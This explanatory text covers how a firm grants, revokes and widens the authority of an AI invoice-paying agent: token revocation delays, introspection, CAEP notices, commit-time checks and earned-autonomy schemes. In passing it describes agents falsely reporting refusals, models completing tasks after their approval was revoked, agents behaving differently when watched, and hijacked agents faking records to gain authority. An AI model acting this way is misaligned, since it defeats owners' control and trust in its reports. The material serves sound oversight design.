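When the agent resubmits an altered request, a service may refuse it or ignore the alteration and pay the stored €4,800. Both are acceptable, because neither makes a payment the owner didn't approve. The reviewer should check the result in the bank's records, because an agent may report a refusal that never happened. The unaltered payment must also succeed, otherwise the service may be rejecting every request.

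## Ending raised authority on time

The owner's approval of the €4,800 payment to Kessler works only once, so it ends when the payment service uses it. Most raised authority covers more than one action, and something else has to end it. Suppose the bookkeeper gives the agent ledger:write so that it can assign a batch of invoices to budget lines. There are five ways her grant could end:

| What ends it | Example | What can go wrong |
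|---|---|---|
| Single use | The agent makes one approved edit | Thirty edits need 30 approvals |
| Expiry | The permission lapses after an hour | It lasts too long if something goes wrong, or too short to finish the job |
| End of task | The last invoice in the batch has a budget line | The agent keeps reporting that it has more to do |
| Revocation | The bookkeeper clicks "disconnect" | The services go on accepting the agent's token |
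| Changed conditions | The bookkeeper leaves the firm | Nobody connects her departure with the agent's permission |

A firm can combine these five limits, and the permission ends at whichever comes first. Every grant should have an expiry time, because that is the only one that still works if everyone forgets about the grant. The end of a task is a good limit if the firm's own software detects it. For example, the accounting service can check that every invoice in the batch has a budget line without relying on the agent.

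### What a late revocation costs

Many services check access tokens locally. The authorisation server signs each token, and the service verifies the signature and reads the expiry time and scopes from the token itself. This is fast, but the service never contacts the authorisation server, so it accepts a revoked token until it expires. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis of Microsoft's sign-in service by the security company ERNW, describes what happens when an administrator disables a compromised account and revokes its refresh tokens. The attacker can't get new access tokens, but any existing one can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

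Suppose the agent gets a 60-minute token at 14:00, and the bookkeeper notices strange edits and revokes the grant at 14:10. If the agent makes r calls a second, the token lasts L seconds and she revokes it t seconds after issue, then

calls accepted after revocation = r × (L − t) = 1 × (3,600 − 600) = 3,000

At its usual pace of 400 calls in an eight-hour day, the agent would make about 42 calls in those 50 minutes. But the sort of agent somebody would want to stop, such as one stuck in a loop, could easily make one call a second.

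With five-minute tokens, the agent could make at most 300 calls after the revocation. The client would renew its token 12 times an hour, but it can use a refresh token, so the bookkeeper wouldn't see extra prompts. The firm has to revoke the refresh token too, or the client will get another access token.

The main drawback of short-lived tokens is lower reliability. If the authorisation server fails for 20 minutes, an agent with a fresh one-hour token can keep working, while one with a five-minute token has to stop. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

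### Asking the authorisation server about each token

A service can instead ask the authorisation server whether a token is still valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this. When the agent requests an edit, the accounting service sends the agent's token to the authorisation server, along with its own credential. The server has to authenticate the service because an attacker could otherwise use the server to test guessed tokens.

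The authorisation server then makes every check that applies to the token. These include whether it has expired, whether anybody has revoked it and whether it is valid at the service that is asking. If the token passes, the reply says so and can include its scopes, user and expiry time. If it fails, the reply should contain only this:

```
{ "active": false }
```

The reply shouldn't give a reason, to avoid disclosing the server's internal state. An investigator therefore needs the authorisation server's log to tell whether a token was revoked or had expired.

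If the accounting service makes this query for every call, it refuses the first call that arrives after 14:10. The delay is small for one agent. If each query took 20 milliseconds, the invoice agent's 400 daily calls would take eight seconds longer in total. A large provider has a harder problem, because every request to any of its services would trigger a second one to the authorisation server. According to ERNW, Microsoft doesn't support introspection in Entra ID for this reason.

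Introspection also makes the accounting service depend on a second system. If each is available 99.9 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are available

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8 per cent

of the time. Downtime in a 30-day month rises from about 43 minutes to 86. The service could accept calls when it gets no answer, but then revocation would stop working during every outage.

Richer lets a service cache an answer, but not past the token's expiry. At one call a second, a 30-second cache reduces the queries from 60 a minute to two, and the agent can make at most 30 calls after a revocation. The firm could reuse answers for reads and make a new query for each edit or payment, since those calls can do the most damage. That would mean 40 new queries for these calls on an ordinary day.

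### Sending notices when something changes

With the third approach, the authorisation server notifies services of a change, so they don't have to keep asking. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define standard messages for this, and the profile (CAEP for short) is now a final specification of the OpenID Foundation. After the bookkeeper revokes the agent's session, the authorisation server could send the accounting service a signed message with contents like these:

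```
{
  "iss": "firm-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "accounts-service",
  "iat": 1791382203,
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "agent-session-5521" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1791382200,
      "initiating_entity": "user"
    }
  }
}
```

The example uses invented values, shortens the event's name and omits the message's identifier. The "sub_id" entry identifies the session, "event_timestamp" is the time of the revocation, 14:10:00, and "iat" is the time the server wrote the message, three seconds later. The accounting service then refuses calls from that session, even though the token's signature is still valid and the token has not expired.

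Other events signal a new password, a device that no longer meets the firm's rules, a change in how strongly the user signed in or a higher risk rating. Another signals that values in a token have changed, which a firm could use to remove ledger:write while keeping the agent's read scopes. The profile covers "human or robotic users", which includes agents, but it has no event for the end of an agent's task.

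How quickly raised authority ends depends on how the revocation message is delivered. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July, lets the sender push each message or the receiver poll for messages. If the accounting service polls once a minute, the agent could make about 60 more calls. A product can comply with the draft by supporting only one of three uses: session revocation, changed credentials or device compliance. A buyer therefore has to ask whether a compliant product sends revocations.

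Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response in its version, Continuous Access Evaluation, but warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay on four services, repeating each test three times and sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. The services enforced rules about network location immediately, because they check the caller's address themselves. ERNW acknowledges that three runs are too few for precise figures, but they are enough to show that the delay can last minutes.

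Coverage is a bigger weakness than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported the system. Even with those 33, the client has to request a token that responds to notices, and someone with a stolen refresh token may be able to request an ordinary one instead. Other companies can't connect their own services directly, so the invoice firm couldn't add its accounting service.

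Microsoft also uses the notices to justify longer tokens, which last up to 28 hours and so need fewer renewals. Microsoft says this improves resilience, which is true if the notices arrive. If the relevant change doesn't trigger a notice, an agent making one call a second could make 100,800 calls before a 28-hour token expired. The documented events don't include removing somebody from a group, which Microsoft says can take up to a day to have effect. ERNW found the longer lifetime on only seven of the 33 resources.

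A mistaken revocation can also take time to undo. If an administrator disables an account and immediately re-enables it, Exchange typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise that the account is enabled.

| How the service checks | Calls accepted after revocation, at one a second | Extra work | If the authorisation server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally, with a 60-minute token | 3,000 in the example | None | Works until the token expires |
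| Locally, with a 5-minute token | At most 300 | A renewal every 5 minutes | Stops within 5 minutes |
| Introspection for every call | None | One query per call | Stops at once |
| Introspection with a 30-second cache | At most 30 | One query every 30 seconds | Stops within 30 seconds |
| Notices | 300 if the notice takes 5 minutes | A message for each change | Works until the token expires, but may miss a revocation |

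Introspection seems the best choice for the invoice agent's edits and payments, since the agent makes few of them and the firm can tolerate a late payment more easily than a wrong one.

### When authority lapses after the check

Even introspection on every call leaves a gap between checking an approval and acting on it. Suppose the payment service checks the owner's approval at 17:20:00 and sends the payment to the bank at 17:20:02. If she withdraws her approval at 17:20:01, the payment still goes out. The gap can be much longer with an agent, which may read an approval and then work for several minutes before acting.

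*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release. The owner then revokes the release's only approval. The release service confirms that neither the software nor its destination has changed, so it still publishes the software and reports success.

The proposed remedy, commit-time authorisation, is to check authority at the last moment when the system can still withhold the effect. The check covers five kinds of evidence, which for Kessler's invoice might be:

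| Evidence | What must be true when the payment goes out |
|---|---|
| Grant | The owner's approval is still in force and covers this payment |
| Premises | The invoice is still unpaid and is the version she approved |
| Dependencies | The search for a matching purchase order has finished |
| Binding | The amount and account number are the ones she approved |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent |

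All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose the owner approves version 7 of an invoice record. The bookkeeper corrects the record, creating version 8, and the owner approves that too but then changes her mind and withdraws the second approval. The first is still in force, but for an outdated version. A service that checks each item separately could combine the live grant from the first approval with the current version number from the second, and pay an invoice that no live approval covers. The correct rule is

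allowed = there is one approval for which all five conditions hold

and not "for each condition, there is some approval that meets it". The rule also works in the agent's favour. If two managers have each approved a payment and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough.

Santos-Grueiro's prototype, CommitGate, applies the rule in four steps:

1. The agent submits the exact action and identifies the approvals that might cover it.
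2. Trusted software collects signed evidence from the service responsible for each fact, so the agent can't supply its own.
3. CommitGate looks for one complete approval and refuses the action if it finds none.
4. The service that makes the change checks again, in the same database transaction as the change.

The last step closes the gap because no revocation can come between the check and the change within a single transaction. Closing the gap is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the change. The first service can issue a short-lived reservation for one exact action, which the second uses up as it makes the change. The reservation can remain valid after the approval is revoked. If it lasts ten seconds and the owner withdraws her approval after two, the action can still go through in the remaining eight, plus any difference between the two services' clocks.

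A payment has a further limit, because the firm can't include the bank in its own database transaction. The firm can withhold the money until the payment service sends the instruction, but after that only the bank can stop the payment.

### How the commit-time check performed

To show that the problem occurs in real products, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained valid after a relevant change. For example, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and OpenClaw ran the new version. In the other 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, so the fault was in the binding, not the timing. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is in other products.

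A second study tested whether agents notice when they lose authority. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while its approval and the conditions for that approval still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table shows how often the agent finished the task without authority when the service did nothing to stop it.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
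|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. The other two columns are more useful. The three stronger models almost always stopped when they received a notice, but a status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. A firm should therefore notify its agent when it revokes authority and still enforce the revocation at the service, because the revocation may come after the agent's last check.

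The enforcement tests compared different kinds of check. In one, a service checked the approval and the record just before acting. It refused when the owner had withdrawn approval before the check, but not when she withdrew it just afterwards. CommitGate refused in both cases. In another, three of the models fixed software bugs and published the results. When the release service ignored approvals, it published all 12 releases whose approval the owner had revoked. With the commit-time check, it published none. In 11 of the 12 runs where the check blocked a release, the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate approval, as its instructions suggested.

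Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that some of these results follow from the design, since the check and the scoring apply the same rule. They show that the software does what it should, but the firm still has to declare every fact that matters. A commit-time check wouldn't have detected a cancelled purchase order if nobody had listed it as a condition.

CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, compared with simpler software that used the same evidence. The whole exchange took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, so speed isn't a serious objection. Wrongly refusing legitimate work is more of a concern:

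- A reservation can expire too soon. With 16 programs changing separate records on cloud computers, about 96 per cent of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and all of them within a second.
- Programs can get in each other's way. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its change made the version number in the others' approvals out of date.
- An agent can invalidate its own approvals. All five models requested two edits to one record together, and the first edit made the approval for the second out of date.

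The invoice agent could avoid the last problem by combining its edits to an invoice into a single action for approval.

Microsoft accepted ADR 0030, which also checks an approval and uses it up in one step, in September 2026, according to Santos-Grueiro's references.

### Permissions that coding agents remember

Some permissions stay in force because nobody set an end for them. When a coding agent asks to run a command, the user can often choose to allow it from then on. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what eight coding agents store after that choice and how the stored permissions build up. Four of the agents (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) save a rule that allows later actions.

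They call their measure conditional history exposure. It is the share of actions needing approval in a fresh installation that run without a prompt after h harmless tasks:

exposure(h) = P(action runs silently after h tasks | action needs approval in a fresh state)

If 50 future actions would have caused a prompt in a fresh installation and 42 of them now run without one, the exposure is 0.84. The figure excludes actions that never needed approval, so it reflects only the approvals the product has saved.

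The researchers built up permissions from coding tasks in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench, then checked them against actions from other tasks.

| Product | What it remembers | Exposure after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI | The command's name | 0.84 |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | 0.12 |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 0.11 |

Goose reached 1.00 after one task. Its example rule covers the whole "shell" tool, which can run any command, so one approval covers almost everything a coding agent does. Gemini CLI went from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two. If a user lets it run "chmod 644 note.txt", which changes the permissions on one file, it saves "chmod" and later allows that command on other files. Codex and OpenCode ended with similar scores even though OpenCode's rules are narrower, so the result also depends on how often people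 repeat the same commands.

These figures describe what builds up when users choose the lasting option. Zhang and colleagues didn't observe real users, and someone who usually gives one-time approval will accumulate less. A high figure isn't entirely bad, because each silent action spares the user a prompt. The products remember approvals for this reason.

The lack of context is harder to defend. Codex's rule still applies in later sessions and other projects, but Codex doesn't record the task, the project or the reason for the approval with it. A user who reviews her rules six months later can't tell which ones she still needs. Tokens can accumulate permissions similarly under the Model Context Protocol, whose clients add each new scope to the earlier ones. Saving an expiry date and a reason with every rule would help, and would take very little effort.

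### Short grants and extra prompts

If remembered permissions expired sooner, users would have to approve more often. How much more often depends on whether the firm shortens the lifetime of the token, which the client can renew by itself, or of the grant behind it, which a person has to approve again.

Suppose the invoice agent spreads its 30 edits evenly over eight hours, one every 16 minutes, and the bookkeeper has to renew the agent's editing permission whenever it expires.

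| Length of each grant | Prompts a day |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 |
| 20 minutes | 15 |
| 1 hour | 8 |
| 8 hours | 1 |

The one-hour grant is a poor compromise. Each grant covers four edits and expires four minutes before the next edit, so the agent still has editing permission for nearly the whole day. The bookkeeper answers seven more prompts than with an eight-hour grant, and the main benefit is that the permission lapses within an hour if she stops answering.

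The firm can do better by having the agent hold its edits and make all 30 at four o'clock, so that one five-minute grant covers them with a single prompt. The books are out of date until then, which is tolerable for budget lines but might not be for a supplier waiting for a correction.

If the work can't be grouped, an all-day grant with five-minute tokens is reasonable for edits, provided the bookkeeper can revoke the grant and the agent's client can't renew its token afterwards. The current token may keep working for a few minutes after she revokes the grant, but the harm is limited because she can undo a wrong edit. Large payments should still need their own single-use approval.

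### Timing the first refusal

The reviewer uses a copy of the firm's systems and gives the agent a 60-minute token with ledger:write. A script uses that token to make one harmless edit per second, such as changing a note on a test invoice. Ten minutes after issuing the token, the reviewer revokes the grant as the bookkeeper would, and records the times of the revocation, the last accepted edit and the first refusal.

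| Time from revocation to first refusal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 1 second | The service asks about the token on every call |
| Up to 30 seconds | The service reuses recent answers |
| Anything up to several minutes | The service waits for a notice |
| 50 minutes | The revocation never reached the service, and the token expired |

The reviewer should repeat the test at least ten times for each service and report the longest delay, because ERNW's results varied from run to run. The firm should set its limit on the delay before testing, for example two seconds for edits and a minute for reads.

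After the first refusal, the agent's client should try to renew its token and fail, while the bookkeeper should still be able to edit the books herself. The reviewer then has the owner approve a payment, pauses the payment service after it has checked the approval, and has the owner withdraw the approval. When the reviewer lets the service continue, it should send nothing to the bank.

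## Widening an agent's standing authority on its record

After a few months without a wrong payment, the invoice firm's owner may want the agent to ask her less often. Allowing this would widen the agent's standing authority based on its record, an approach often called earned authority or earned autonomy. A useful record can take from two weeks to several years to build.

### How long a useful record takes

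Suppose the agent has made n payments and none was wrong. If each payment independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At 10 payments a day, the agent needs 30 days without a failure to support a bound of 1 per cent, and 300 days for 0.1 per cent. If it works five days a week, those periods are six weeks and 60 weeks.

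The agent's true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the record can't show that yet. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so reaching 1 per cent takes 47 days instead of 30.

Counting all ten payments together is too generous, because the agent may go wrong far more often on the two unusual ones than on the eight routine ones. If the firm keeps a separate record for each kind of action, the waits are very different:

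| Kind of action | Actions a day | Working days for a 1% bound | Working days for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning invoices to budget lines | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Payments of up to €1,000 to known suppliers | 8 | 38 | 375 |
| Payments that are larger or go to a new supplier | 2 | 150 | 1,500 |

The last figure is about six years. The agent builds its record fastest on the work where mistakes cost least.

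Safety engineers have the same difficulty with "proven-in-use" arguments, which use a product's service history to justify a new use. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation that the two strictest safety levels require a million operating hours and at least two years' experience with different equipment. One machine would take 114 years to run for a million hours, so the history has to come from many copies.

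Aviation offers a way to start with less evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more over its life. The tests can't support a claim about all those flights, but they may support one about a small fleet for its first six months. If that period passes without failure, it supports a claim about a larger fleet for the next six months. The invoice firm could similarly raise the payment limit a little at a time. But the aviation argument also relies on evidence of how engineers designed and checked the software, and the firm has little comparable evidence about a language model.

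### What makes a clean record misleading

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this kind of calculation: the trials are independent and come from the same mix of work as future use, the system stays the same, and whoever judges the results recognises failures accurately. Every one of these assumptions could fail for the invoice agent.

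A new model version is the clearest case. The old version made the 300 payments but no longer makes the decisions, and a record that takes 300 working days will probably span several versions. The old record still counts, but for less than it seems to. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines a similar problem for autonomous vehicles that move to new driving conditions. It assumes that the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions and none in the old, the method supports 84.4 per cent confidence in the vehicle. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises that only to about 89.9 per cent, and further old evidence adds almost nothing.

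The firm can shorten the wait by running the new version on past invoices in a copy of its systems, because the calculation depends on the number of trials, not on how many days have passed. This works only for kinds of invoice that the firm already has and for which it knows the correct outcome.

New kinds of task change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. An agent that has paid 300 stationery bills may never have seen a builder's invoice with staged payments. The 300 bills may also count as fewer than 300 independent trials. If they arrive in 30 batches with identical layouts, and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, n is 30 and the bound is about 10 per cent.

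Failures that nobody notices look like successes. If the owner catches only a share d of the wrong payments, a record with no known failures supports a bound of

3 / (d × n)

so if she catches half, 300 apparently clean payments support 2 per cent, not 1. A good record can also lower d. In the experiments behind *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models cut their checks on a proven partner by roughly 60 to 85 per cent, compared with the same models without memory. That wasn't simply carelessness, because agents that went on checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision. But a firm that uses one agent to check another shouldn't assume that the checking stays constant.

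The log also has to contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records which note a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also explain that an intervention hides what would have happened without it. If the owner refuses a forged invoice that the agent tried to pay, the firm loses no money, but the log should still count a failure by the agent. Otherwise the firm would be using the combined performance of the agent and the owner to justify removing the owner's review.

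Finally, an agent may behave differently when somebody is watching. A language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real work, perhaps because the test invoices are formatted more neatly. A fraudster who can influence the agent also has a reason to keep it well behaved until its payment limit rises. The firm can check a random sample of finished payments against bank records, without revealing in the agent's input which ones it will check. This reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out.

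### A ceiling that no record can raise

If records are this fragile, the firm needs a limit that holds even when a record is wrong. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes two controls that the user sets when granting authority. A "transition envelope" lists the changes to the agent or its task that leave the grant valid. An authority ceiling limits what the agent can ever do under that grant.

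Below the ceiling, authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only when the agent meets conditions that the grant specifies. Software outside the agent's control then calculates

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

Suppose the owner lets the agent pay known suppliers up to €1,000 without asking and sets €2,500 as the highest that limit can go. After a long clean record, the firm's software proposes raising the limit to €3,000. The limit rises only to €2,500. The owner can still approve a €4,000 payment herself, but the agent can't make one alone, however good its record.

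The envelope is a separate check. If the firm's AI supplier replaces the model and the envelope doesn't allow for that, the software suspends the grant, even if the agent's next payment is only €20. Zhang and Zhang identify six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date. Applied to the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| What changes | Example | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
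| How the agent decides | A new model or new instructions | Evaluate it again before restoring earned authority |
| What it can reach | A tool that opens web links | Recalculate its authority, and narrow it if necessary |
| Who does the work | A second agent matches the invoices | Give that agent only what matching needs |
| The stage of the task | The agent moves from matching to paying | Require separate permission to pay |
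| What it trusts | It saves a supplier's note as a lasting rule | Record the source, and review before large payments |
| The controls around it | Somebody turns off the daily limit | Stop payments until someone with authority over the controls resolves it |

The change in the fourth row is easy to miss because the agent and its tools stay the same. A system that checks only for new software would continue as if nothing had changed.

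The owner has to decide which changes to the agent matter for each grant, because responding to every change would be as bad as ignoring them all. For example, a grant tied to an exact copy of the agent would lapse whenever the agent saved a harmless note.

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent can't take its effects past the ceiling, provided that every protected action goes through the controlling software, that this software has an accurate record of what each action can do, and that the agent can't alter the software. They ran no experiment. The second condition is hard to meet. If an update made the payment tool store new bank details as well as pay, software that still treated it as making payments only would allow both. The proof also covers individual actions, not their combined effects, so an agent with permission to read prices and send email could still leak the prices.

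The proposed first experiment would measure how often an old grant persists after a change, how often the agent then exceeds its original limits, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to authorise the agent again. Until somebody runs it, nobody knows how many interruptions the envelope causes.

Their analysis also shows that if an agent can produce the evidence for its own promotion, for example by logging its payments as successful, a hijacked agent could raise its authority to the ceiling. The firm should therefore set the ceiling no higher than the authority it would accept the agent having on the first day. To guarantee a tighter limit, at least one condition for promotion must be outside the agent's control, such as the owner's signature, an independent evaluation or a date. A date limits how fast a false record can increase the agent's authority, though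 it doesn't make the agent more trustworthy.

Earned authority should also lapse when the agent stops using it. Otherwise it tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Lapsing reduces accidents, but a hijacked agent could earn the authority back in the same way.

### Turning conduct into a score

The ceiling limits how far authority can rise, but the firm still needs a rule for moving it up and down below that limit. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study one such rule, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy. It takes three estimates between 0 and 1 and combines them:

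score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

With trust of 0.8, stability of 0.7 and risk of 0.4,

score = 0.40 + 0.21 − 0.08 = 0.53

The policy has six levels, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. A score of 0.53 corresponds to level 3.

The agent's first level depends only on its current score, but later changes also depend on its earlier scores. To rise from level 3 to level 4, the agent must score at least 0.70 three times in a row, which is the 0.65 boundary plus a margin of 0.05. The policy lowers the agent's level only if its score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, and then immediately moves it to the level that matches the new score. For example, a drop from 0.53 to 0.42 moves the agent to level 2.

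If the score falls by 0.05 at a time, however, the agent keeps its level. After seven such steps the score is 0.18, which corresponds to level 0, but the agent is still at level 3.

Shihab and colleagues tested the policy on 100 simulated sequences of trust, stability and risk. Each had 100 steps, with a sudden deterioration at step 40 and a recovery starting at step 60. The policy cut authority immediately, while a comparison policy that needed three readings before changing authority in either direction took two steps longer. The tested policy restored authority after an average of 10.7 steps, compared with 17.1, although the whole difference came from about a third of the sequences. The drawback of restoring authority sooner was that trust was still below 0.60 for 55.5 per cent of the increases after recovery, compared with 48.0 per cent under the other policy.

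A second simulation spread the same deterioration over more steps. The table shows how many of the 20 deterioration steps the agent spent at a higher level than its score supported:

| How the deterioration arrived | Trust-responsive policy | Comparison policy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.81 | 9.79 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| Over 10 steps | 18.15 | 10.28 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.89 | 9.85 |

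In the two slowest cases, the trust-responsive policy never lowered the agent's level, so it did no better than a level that never changes. This is a serious weakness for the invoice agent, whose errors might rise slowly as suppliers change their invoice formats. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second rule that responds to a low score however slowly the score fell, but they haven't tested one.

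The levels aren't tied to concrete permissions, so level 3 doesn't correspond to any payment limit. The simulations involved no real agent. The weights and boundaries are design choices that nobody has calibrated against real failures. The highest possible score is 0.8, and rising to level 5 requires 0.85, so no agent can climb to the top level with these settings.

Adding the three estimates together also hides useful differences. An agent with trust and stability of 0.9 scores 0.54 when the risk is 0.9, almost the same as the earlier example. A large payment with high risk should require the owner's approval however well the agent has behaved.

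### Tying authority to the evidence behind it

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, avoids a single score. The firm records which evidence supports each safety claim about the agent, and which permissions depend on that claim. Authority then changes as follows:

1. The owner sets a ceiling.
2. For each piece of evidence, the software checks whether it is valid, meaning authentic and in date, and whether it applies to present conditions.
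3. Evidence that passes both checks supports claims, such as "this agent matches invoices to orders reliably".
4. The firm's policy determines which permissions those claims justify, up to the ceiling.
5. If the permissions change, the software increases a version number and refuses any waiting action authorised under the old one.

Step 2 contains the most useful idea. Suppose the firm tested the agent on 3,000 invoices in March and the supplier replaced the agent's model in June. The March results are still true, but they describe the old model. A system that checked only whether the test report was genuine and in date would still rely on it.

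Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose model changes. The agent can still analyse shares and make recommendations, but it loses the authority to place orders until new evidence supports restoring it. A trader who accepts more risk could instead let the agent make simulated trades.

The prototype controlled a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In one test, the agent stayed the same, but the market moved outside the conditions covered by the agent's evaluation. The agent's limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost the ability to trade live, then it regained both when the market returned to normal. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colours did not affect the agent's authority. In another test, two policies received identical evidence, but one withdrew live trading while the other kept it with a limit of $5,000. The evidence therefore doesn't settle how much authority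 an agent should have, because somebody still has to choose how much risk to accept.

These tests show that the software follows its rules in one simulated setting, but not that the rules list every dependency that matters or that the method prevents harm. Shajari reports that authority shrank after the model swap but doesn't give the new limits, and didn't test an agent that changes itself as it learns.

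Shajari acknowledges that Zhang and Zhang had already proposed a fixed ceiling with evidence-based increases below it. The main difference lies in what happens after a change:

| Proposal | What widens authority | What a new model does | Evidence for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang | Meeting the grant's conditions, up to a ceiling | Suspends any grant whose envelope doesn't allow it | Proofs |
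| Shihab and colleagues | Three high scores in a row | Nothing, unless the score then drops sharply | 100 simulated sequences |
| Shajari | Claims that current evidence supports, up to a ceiling | Removes permissions that relied on evidence about the old model | Tests with a simulated broker |

The invoice firm could use the ceiling and label each piece of evidence with the model version it covers. The score seems least useful to the firm, since the owner couldn't tell from a level of 3 which payments the agent had handled well.

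### When earned authority is worth having

The main argument for earned authority is that it reduces approval prompts without giving a new agent full authority on its first day. The benefit depends on the action. If the bookkeeper spends 15 seconds approving each of 30 budget edits a day, letting the agent make them alone saves her about 31 hours a year. Ten working days of edits can support a 1 per cent bound on the agent's error rate, and she can undo a wrong edit.

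Extending the agent's authority to the two large or unfamiliar payments a day would save the owner about two hours a year. After 150 days without a failure, the record would still be compatible with a 1 per cent failure rate, or five wrong payments a year, which would cost €20,000 at €4,000 each. The true rate may be far lower, and the owner would miss some wrong payments even when checking them, but the saving is too small to justify the risk.

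*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would similarly let agents hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks if their reputation score is high enough, while permissions for high-stakes work would vary with the risk. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) applies the idea to each skill separately, using four levels. At the lowest level, an agent may only draft actions, and at the second, a person must approve each one. At the third, the agent acts while a person checks a sample, and at the fourth, it acts freely with later audits. The invoice agent could be at the third level for budget edits and the second for large payments. The agent can't change its own level, and sensitive actions still need approval at every level. The design leaves open how results should move a skill between levels.

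The strongest reason for caution is that an agent can build a good record from small payments. After 300 correct payments of €10 each, the firm could trust it with €4,000 at once on the strength of that record, having risked only €3,000 in total. Counting only payments of a similar size and kind prevents this, but means that building a record again takes a long time.

An agent's record of ordinary work is also weak evidence of how it will behave under attack. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused trouble only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such faults hardly matter in ordinary operation, but an attacker can search for the unusual input that triggers one and send it right away. Zhao therefore treats reliability claims as a supplement to security arguments, not a replacement.

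A company with a thousand invoice agents would save far more prompts. It could also pool their records, which would cover 3,000 large payments in two days. But if all the agents use the same model, one well-designed forged invoice might fool them all, so their payments are far from independent.

### Swapping the model

The reviewer uses a copy of the firm's systems in which the agent has already earned some authority. The agent can make budget edits alone, and its limit for known suppliers has risen from €1,000 to the €2,500 ceiling. The owner has also approved the €4,800 payment to Kessler, which has not yet gone out. The reviewer replaces only the model, then has the agent attempt each action.

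| Action after the swap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open an invoice | Succeeds, if the owner has decided that read access survives a new model |
| Assign an invoice to a budget line | Waits for the bookkeeper's approval |
| Pay a known supplier €900 | Succeeds, because this limit came from a fixed rule and not from the record |
| Pay a known supplier €2,000 | Waits for the owner's approval |
| Complete the €4,800 payment to Kessler | Succeeds, because the payment service pays from its stored copy |
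| Pay a known supplier €3,000 without approval | Refused, as it was before the swap |

If the €2,000 payment goes through, the new model has inherited the old one's record. If the agent can't even open an invoice, the firm has tied more permissions to the model version than it meant to. The reviewer should also put the old model back, change something harmless, such as the dashboard's colours, and confirm that the agent keeps every permission.

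An AI supplier may update a model without changing its name or telling customers, so the hardest version of the test replaces the model but keeps the name. If the agent can still pay €2,000 without approval, the firm is relying on its supplier to announce every change. The firm can rely less on the supplier by giving the agent the same set of old invoices each week and suspending the higher limit if its answers change.
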